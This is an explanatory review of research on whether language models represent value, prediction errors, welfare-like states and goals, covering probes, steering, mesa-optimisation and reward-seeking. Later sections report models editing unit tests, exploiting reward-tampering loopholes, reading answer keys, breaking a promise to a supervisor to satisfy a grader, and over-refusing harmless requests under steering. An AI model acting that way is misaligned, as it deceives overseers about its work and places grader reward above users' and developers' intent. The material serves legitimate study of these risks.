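Steered Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 70 of the 100 maps, although its probe was right in about 98% of the earlier test states. An agent that carried out the probe's choices directly would probably do much better. The edits therefore convey only part of the information the probe can extract, and the controller needs labels from outside the model to extract it.

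### An unused evaluation, or one the probe puts together

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent which action is better but don't reliably use this information. But a probe trained on correct answers can combine facts that the model keeps separate. Their probes also recovered the map, with 96 to 98% of squares correct. If the activations contain the direction of the goal and the positions of the obstacles, a weighted sum of these might rank the moves well even if no part of the network compares the moves. The model would then have the information needed to value each move, but it would not have computed a value that it could fail to use.

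Models can fail to act on values they have worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma 2 27B write out the scores that a standard exploration algorithm assigns to each action, and then choose an action. The model could calculate the scores and still not follow them. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases where GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way. These examples make it plausible that a model can have an evaluation it doesn't use, but they don't involve probes, so they don't show that the probes in the grid and the shop have found one.

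The best evidence from the paper itself is that the probes are linear and take detours into account. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't search a map for a route. Linear probes are also less able to learn a task on their own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed this using arbitrary labels that a probe could get right only by memorising them. A more flexible probe scored 92.8% on these labels and a linear one 71.2%, although they identified parts of speech equally well. The grid probe worked on new maps, so memorisation isn't the main worry here. But on a small grid with few obstacles, a linear probe could learn that stepping sideways usually beats turning back, even if neither the model nor the probe had calculated a route.

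The steering results don't show which explanation is right, because a weak response to the probe's direction fits both. The paper acknowledges that blocking a square may change more than value. Doing so changes the text, the available moves and probably the move the model is about to make, so NVT could work by carrying a preference for a particular action. Shuffling wouldn't reveal this, because it breaks the link with action preferences as well as the link with values. A better test would fit NVT only on pairs of prompts where the values change but the model's chosen move stays the same.

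Another useful control is to train a classifier on the contents of the prompt instead of the activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) did this for probes that predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow, and the probes beat the classifier by 16 to 20 percentage points. For the shop, the classifier would need each product's wording, price and position in the search results. For the grid, it would need the direction of the goal and the state of every square. If such a classifier matched the probe, the probe would give little reason to think the model had evaluated the actions.

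One could also keep the map but prompt the model to get as far from the goal as possible. A probe that reads the model's evaluation of the moves should then reverse its ranking. If the ranking stays the same, the probe is reading the map's geometry. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in a robot-control model in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. Their probe predicted progress through a task with an r² of 0.95, but its output hardly changed when the instruction named a different object. After they retrained it on swapped instructions, it responded to the change, but its r² on the original task fell to 0.33.

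Finally, researchers could remove the decodable value from the activations in states where the model currently chooses well. If the model uses this value only some of the time, some of those good choices should still depend on it, so removing it should make the choices worse, and by more than removing an equally large signal unrelated to value. If it didn't, the good choices would have to come from something else.

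## What training on reward leaves inside a language model

When a reward appears in the prompt, a language model can read it, and any prediction error has to arise in the model's activations. During training on reward, the model usually isn't shown the reward. It writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores them and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The training program can also compute a quantity that serves as a prediction error. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the program compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The two rewarded answers are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below, and these differences help determine how the model's weights change. The average serves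 as a value estimate, but the program computes it outside the model, and the model doesn't have to represent it.

A network trained this way on the two-room task might learn only to move on from room A and open the chest in room B. Reward would have shaped its weights, but the weights would contain no estimate of reward. The habit would also carry over to every later prompt, unlike something learned in context, which is lost when the context ends. A model could therefore compute TD errors when it reads rewards in a prompt and still show no sign of them after training on reward.

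### A maze of neutral emoji

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026), a New York University study, trained language models to move through an emoji maze. At each step the model picks one of four directions. A triangular ruler brings a reward, a card index brings a punishment, and a receipt is neutral. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, gives the amounts as 20, −10 and −0.1, respectively.

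The emoji matter because most training on reward involves behavior that already has meaning for the model. A model rewarded for writing insecure code may start to behave badly elsewhere, but it already associates insecure code with bad intentions, so the effect may not come from the reward itself. The ruler and card index emoji have few such associations. Han and colleagues also swapped the rewarded and punished emoji and got the same effects, so associations learned from the training text can't explain the results.

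### Why the neutral moves matter

After training, the researchers recorded the model's activations for moves that led to each emoji and averaged them. If a_R, a_P and a_N are the averages for rewarded, punished and neutral moves, the two vectors are

reward vector = a_R − mean(a_P, a_N)

punishment vector = a_P − mean(a_R, a_N)

Han and colleagues report that these vectors point in almost opposite directions. Without the neutral moves, this would be trivial, because the reward vector would be a_R − a_P and the punishment vector would be a_P − a_R, which are exact opposites whatever the model has learned.

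Including neutral moves makes the result informative, but less so than it might seem. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The table shows the similarity that three arrangements of the averages would have if the two comparison groups count equally. The last column compares each outcome with neutral moves alone.

| Arrangement of the three averages | Cosine with the formulas above | Cosine against neutral only |
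|---|---|---|
| On a line, neutral in the middle | −1 | −1 |
| All equally far apart | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rewarded and punished together, neutral far away | close to 1 | close to 1 |

Three unrelated groups of activations would be roughly equally far apart, so the formulas alone would produce a cosine of about −0.5. Africa puts the original study's cosine at about −0.85 and found −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, both much more negative. Africa also counts Qwen3-4B as a success, but its cosine of −0.54 is hardly different from what unrelated groups would give. Han and colleagues' better evidence comes from comparing each outcome only with neutral moves. The vectors still point in opposite directions, whereas unrelated groups would give a positive cosine. The neutral average lies between the other two, although the three averages form more of a triangle than a line.

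The opposition seems to depend on learning the maze. Averaged over late layers, the cosine for Africa's Qwen3-14B was 0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B that never mastered the maze, it ended at 0.09. In early layers the cosine is strongly negative in every model, but only because the ruler and the card index are different tokens.

### What the vectors do outside the maze

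Han and colleagues then added the vectors to the activations of models doing unrelated tasks. Adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty and refuse more requests, including harmless ones. It also made them backtrack excessively in their reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. When the researchers converted the punishment vector directly into next-token scores, words for failure and impossibility scored high. The vector also aligned with directions for negative emotions.

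Even without steering, activations lay further towards the reward end of the axis when the model answered correctly, both on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis doesn't only measure confidence. The link with correctness is the most useful result for the question of value, because the emoji maze doesn't teach a model which exam answers are right.

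Most of these effects also appear in models that were never trained on the maze. When the researchers added a trained model's vectors to the original model, its sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals shifted in the same way. The axis also tracked correct answers in the original model, but it did not distinguish good moves from bad ones in the maze, because that model had not been trained to prefer rulers. Training seems to have connected the emoji to a direction that was already in use. Han and colleagues found the effects even in models trained only to predict text, and the ICML version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, concludes that reinforcement learning did not create the axis.

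Finding a direction in an untrained model isn't enough to support that conclusion. In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it to the reasoning model trained from that base made the model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model had the direction but lacked the mechanism to act on it, whereas the untrained models in the maze study already had both.

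The effects largely persisted in a control experiment that replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example moves without any reward. The axis may therefore reflect which outcomes the model has learned to approach or avoid, whether or not the training used reward.

### Functional welfare and the case against it

Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis. Welfare here means how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to how the system behaves, and they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

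Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, argue that no current measure can settle whether an AI system has welfare. Developers can train a model to express more or less distress, and can adjust its activations just as easily. Researchers can also choose whichever measure gives the result they want. A wrong welfare measure causes no harm that others can check, whereas a failed privacy safeguard does. Xiao, Dai and colleagues think agreement between several measures doesn't help much, since the same training could have produced all the results.

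The steering results are vulnerable to this objection. If adding a vector makes a model sound miserable, that shows only that researchers can make it sound that way. But the objection mainly concerns moral welfare, and the functional claim is easier to test. A direction taken from a maze could have failed to track correct answers on an exam, but it did track them, and Han and colleagues did not adjust the model to make it do so.

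Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply to Xiao and colleagues with three tests. Several measures should move together, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to change its state should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. Africa co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent of the replication.

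Jhaveri and colleagues applied the tests to Gemma 3 27B without steering, by repeatedly rejecting its answers. Several signs of frustration increased, and the model's rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both frustration and rule-breaking, even when the histories were identical. This is better evidence than steering because models' answers are rejected in ordinary use. However, repeated failure also makes it useful to read the answer key, whatever the model's state. The researchers acknowledge that natural states are weaker and less consistent than steered ones.

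The welfare label also covers two processes that could change independently. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the axis reflects both whether a model registers failure and how it reacts. Steering towards the reward end might reduce backtracking by weakening the model's reaction to a mistake or by making it represent the mistake as a success, and only the second would change something like a value estimate.

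### A neighbouring axis made from rewards in the prompt

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used rewards in the prompt to find a similar direction in Qwen3-8B. Another model wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. To compute the direction, the researchers took the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule and subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it.

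On competition mathematics, the projection onto this axis fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards the high end made the model backtrack less often and made it more likely to say its answer would be correct. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of expected success, but the contrast they used to build it fits that description imperfectly. The assistant already knows the rule by this point, so its chance of success is high even before it writes the dash. The contrast is closer to one between an unmet requirement and a met one.

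The study also shows how weight updates can alter such a signal. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The preferred word had the highest projection of the available options in 21% of trials before training, roughly the chance rate, and in 36.2% afterwards. When these models had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value.

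However, the axis didn't guide the model's choice of word, which a value estimate that drives decisions should do. Raising an option's projection onto the axis in the user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. The signal seems to affect how confidently the model continues after choosing.

### Following features through mathematics training

Training on mathematics is closer to how developers use reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during 600 steps of GRPO. An answer earned a reward only if the number was correct and appeared inside answer tags or a box.

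SAE features are hard to compare across training because feature numbering is arbitrary in each separately trained SAE, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues avoided this by pooling activations from the original model and all its saved checkpoints, training a single SAE on them and then freezing it. Each feature then refers to the same direction throughout, so they could measure how its average activation changes.

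Training substantially changed about ten of the 12,288 features in layer 27, the main layer studied. The features that strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. The largest change in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6, so training mostly affected layers close to the output.

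To test whether the amplified features caused the higher scores, the researchers added those features' directions to the original model and graded its answers with and without the format requirement.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

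Training more than tripled the model's score on the measure used for reward. But the model reached the correct number only 3.3 percentage points more often, well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from putting answers it could already find where the grader checked for them. Steering reproduced all of this improvement, although the figure in the abstract is about 80%. Steering in random directions did not have the same effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced the score to zero.

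*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that starting an answer with the word "To" produces about 75% of the gain from adding a reward-trained vector at the last layer.

Training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate produced a larger gain. The model reached the correct number on 40.8% of problems, compared with 30.0% for the original in that evaluation. The original may already have had part of this ability. In a related model, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the original got wrong with its most probable answer and the trained version got right. The original solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Examples in the prompt can also bring out some of this ability. On GSM8K, they raised an untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after training. On the harder MATH-500, they produced only about a third of the gain from training.

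Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that matters for arithmetic. Removing it from the trained model reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, regardless of format, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. In other comparisons in the paper, the loss was 30 points or more, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing the arithmetic features had almost no effect on logic and general-knowledge questions. In one example, the model without them still set out its solution in orderly steps but got the numbers wrong, which suggests that these features help do the calculation rather than estimate whether it will succeed.

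Adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stay active during a solution in the trained model but fade in the original. Reward training seems to have changed how long the model sustains a computation, which a fixed vector can't easily reproduce.

### Good outcomes or unexpected ones

The maze study found a signal that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and the mathematics study found changes in formatting and calculation, but neither found a prediction error.

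If the maze axis carried prediction errors, the response to a ruler should fade as the model learned where its moves led, as the monkeys' dopamine response to expected juice did. Africa's results suggest the reverse, since the opposition between reward and punishment became strong only with more training. This is only a hint, because the cosine used to measure that opposition captures direction, not strength. The supervised fine-tuning result also fits a general success signal better than a reward prediction error.

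That signal could be a value estimate, but Han and colleagues have not shown that it varies with the amount of reward or the delay before the reward. With discounting, the value of a move should decrease with each extra step between the model and the ruler, while a label for "good move" would stay the same.

The mathematics study was not designed to find either quantity. Du and colleagues measured changes mainly at the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything, and averaged them over many problems. A prediction error depends on how one particular solution turns out, so this average would hide it. The SAE also leaves just over half of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some features rose with reward over the 13 checkpoints, including one for paragraph breaks with a correlation of 0.93. That correlation shows only that the feature grew stronger as the model's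 scores improved, not that it responds when an answer earns a reward.

To look for a prediction error directly, researchers could train a model on mazes where one corridor nearly always leads to a ruler and another nearly always leads to a card index, then put a ruler at the end of both. A signal for good outcomes should respond equally to the two rulers, while a prediction error should respond much more to the unexpected one. If the first corridor ended in a receipt instead, a prediction error should turn negative, although nothing bad had happened.

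## Whether these findings show that a model has goals

Even if the missing experiments all succeeded, and showed that a language model estimates value, computes prediction errors and uses them to improve its policy, they would not show that the model has a goal. Having a goal and running a particular algorithm are different properties, and a system can have either without the other.

### The argument from learned optimisers

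Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give the strongest form of the inference in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because a human designer did the searching.

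Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that earn a high reward. If the resulting network also searches, it has an objective of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies this objective, and training keeps whatever works on the training tasks.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. A network that looks for routes to doors will earn the same reward as one that looks for routes to red things. If the doors are then painted blue and the maze contains other red objects, the network that looks for red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to one of those objects instead of a door.

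In-context policy iteration fits the definition of an optimiser quite well because it searches through policies. The small transformers of Jiuqi Wang and colleagues wouldn't count as optimisers, because they only perform policy evaluation, which means estimating values for a fixed policy.

This would matter for safety testing, because a model that improves its policy in context may behave differently after a thousand rewarded steps than it did at the start. For example, a coding agent that works for hours and sees a test score after every change might discover that editing the tests raises the score faster than fixing the program does. An evaluation with short prompts would not reveal this, nor would comparing the model's weights before and after, because the weights do not change.

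Hubinger and colleagues' argument assumes that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. This step is weak, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Two ways to measure goal-directedness

Other researchers define goal-directedness by what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. The paper measures how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a given goal with some level of competence.

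For a single decision with n options, the measure is

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The predicted policy π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility measures how well an outcome serves the goal. At β = 0 the predicted agent acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

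In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. The measure doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69.

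The measure also works for unknown goals, by taking the best score over a set of possible utility functions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick perfectly optimises the objective of doing whatever that brick does, so the choice of set is important.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

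GD = (R − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Here R is the agent's average performance, R_random is the performance of random actions, and R_capable is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

To estimate R_capable, the researchers split a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can repeat its measurements, which are noisy. The researchers test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. Two blocks chosen at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm. If the model could build 17 cm towers given its measuring accuracy but builds 16 cm towers, then GD = 1/2.

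Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. These models are long out of date, but the method still applies.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a mouse has a poor sense of smell, always follows its nose and finds the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, because it does as well as its sense of smell allows. It scores 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, unless the analysis includes what the mouse smelled.

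Neither measure requires a particular mechanism. The table shows both measures for three agents that start in room A of the two-room task, with discounted reward as the goal.

| Agent | Searches internally | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule: move, then open | No | 1.39 | 1 |
| Runs policy iteration and follows the result | Yes | 1.39 | 1 |
| Runs policy iteration and then acts at random | Yes | 0 | 0 |

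The agent with the fixed rule gets the maximum score on both measures without calculating anything, and the agent that ignores its own calculations scores zero.

### From a value signal to a goal

The value signal may represent another agent's expected rewards rather than the model's own. When Llama 3 70B predicted the recorded moves of Q-learning agents, some of its features matched the agents' TD errors. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything its decisions cannot affect. Llama's predictions couldn't change a recorded game, so its goal-directedness towards those agents' points is zero, however closely its features tracked their errors. In the Two-Step Task, Llama's own choices earned the points, so its goal-directedness towards them could be positive.

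It is also often unclear what the value signal measures. Xu and colleagues found value neurons using a probe that learned to predict whether an answer would be marked correct. On a mathematics benchmark, a correct answer usually also looks correct and matches the grader's answer key, so the same activations could predict all three. As in the red-door example, the objectives are hard to separate, but here the researcher can't tell which one the signal refers to. Studying a model that has learned to pass programming tasks by editing the unit tests could help distinguish them. Its value signal might rise when the program is going to work, or only when the tests are going to pass.

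Even a correctly identified signal may have little influence on what the model does. Qwen2.5-7B usually failed to reach the goal in its grids, although a probe could nearly always read the best move from its activations. If the model had worked out the best move, its failure to use that ability would be evidence, under Everitt and colleagues' definition, that it was less goal-directed.

Finally, a goal learned in context may not outlast the context. In the Two-Step Task, Llama could learn to prefer the apple state over the orange one, but the next prompt would start without that preference. Agents that keep notes or work in very long contexts could keep such preferences longer. A general tendency to pursue whatever the prompt presents as reward would be much more durable, because it would be stored in the weights and any new prompt could trigger it. The Two-Step Task can't show whether Llama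 has this tendency, since the prompt assigned it the role of a reinforcement learner.

### Goals without a value signal

The absence of TD errors also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Fang and Rajan's transformer reached rewards efficiently in unfamiliar environments, but they found no good evidence that it computed values. A safety team that found no TD errors in such a network would learn very little about any goals it has.

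The mechanism still affects how an agent behaves when circumstances change. If someone empties the chest in room B, the agent with the fixed rule will keep opening it, while the agent that runs policy iteration will learn to take the small prize in room A. Evidence of in-context reinforcement learning is therefore more useful for predicting how an agent will adapt, and for judging how far we can trust tests of its current behaviour, than for deciding whether it has a goal.

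### Whether reward becomes the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against expecting models trained on reward to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would meet this definition if it chose the reward over the pizza. The definition is about choices, so a reward optimiser need not represent reward internally or search for it.

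Turner's argument rests on how reward works in policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. The network usually doesn't see the reward, which only strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If those computations were about pizza, training may produce an agent that pursues pizza. They may also be about something other than what earned the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

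Some of the disagreement over this essay comes from the word "target". The training algorithm is designed to maximise reward, but Turner's claim is about the trained model's target. In 2023 he also limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient training, so it doesn't cover agents that plan by maximising a reward function or settle what happens in context, where the reward is text that the model reads.

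Language models raise a more serious difficulty because they have read about graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore guess what a grader will reward without ever receiving the reward as an input, and guessing well helps on almost any task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about how reward would serve some further aim. The same argument makes several similar goals plausible too.

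Researchers have started to put this argument into equations. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model that resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. In its basic form, if p is the probability that a model reasons about its grader, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward with such reasoning and R₀ the average without it. If both ways of thinking earn the same, p stays where it is. In the toy model, a network can eventually reach a perfect score either way, but each way of thinking improves with practice, and practice in one environment can carry over to others. Reasoning about the grader can therefore spread because it improves faster, even though the tasks never require it.

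Training in a variety of environments should strengthen this effect. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training evenly among ten environments. The model can practice a trick that works in only one of them for a tenth of the training, but it can practice guessing what the grader will reward throughout. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that the debate currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give researchers a shared basis for testing them. Researchers could test the argument from variety this way.

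Models do learn to exploit flaws in their training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering, and the models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. But an exploit can be a narrow habit. For example, a model might always mark difficult unit tests to be skipped without any concept of a grader. To show that a model seeks reward, researchers have to change its beliefs about reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

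### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by fine-tuning models on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They began with a harmless choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list in Python, a comprehension or a for-loop. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. Another copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference between how often the two copies use comprehensions:

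gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. The two parties must have opposite preferences because, in earlier trials where the documents described only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, since a model could imitate such descriptions.

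To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. This run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. A general improvement in absorbing documents would not obviously produce this pattern.

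Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
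|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint also comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, although its developers supposedly wanted the task done. Neither a simple drive to finish tasks nor a simple commitment to honesty can explain both this result and the 87%.

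However, the documents did more than change beliefs about the grader. For the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more salient. They also described situations similar to the test. In a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late checkpoint.

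Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing unit tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit unit tests.

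This is the best evidence so far that training on reward can make a language model pursue a grader's approval. It doesn't show that the model values approval for its own sake, because a model that pleased its grader to avoid modification, and so protect some other goal, would give the same results. The evidence for an increase during training also comes from a single run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. That result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a null result could come from a poor set-up. Still, it gives some support to the best-supported part of Turner's argument, that we shouldn't assume every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

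### Comparing an agent's choices with its beliefs

None of these tests requires access to a model's activations, but activations can help explain a failure. An agent that moves away from its goal may not be pursuing it, or may be wrong about where it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish between these two explanations in GPT-OSS-20B.

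In the behavioural tests, rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Whatever the reason, the goal in the prompt was not the only influence on the agent's moves.

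The researchers then used a probe to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations before each move, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a promising way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, but the figure needs a comparison with chance. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal on any map, so some of the mistakes would be optimal even on a randomly distorted map. If the decoded maps showed what the agent believed, they should also fit its moves better than the real grids do, but they fit worse, at about 83% compared with 87%. The researchers attribute this to imprecise estimates of where the agent and the goal are. Allowing several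 candidate positions improved the fit, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The earlier activations were more informative for sequences of five or more moves, although the decoder got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The model seems to begin with a rough plan and then focus on the next step. As with the maps, this shows what the activations contain, and replacing activations at a single layer did not change the agent's choices.

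Anthropic has reported a more successful intervention on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. Probes showed that the model represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This connects a model's internal representations to the pursuit of reward more directly than the studies of value and dopamine neurons do, but a representation of the grader need not involve a value estimate or a prediction error.
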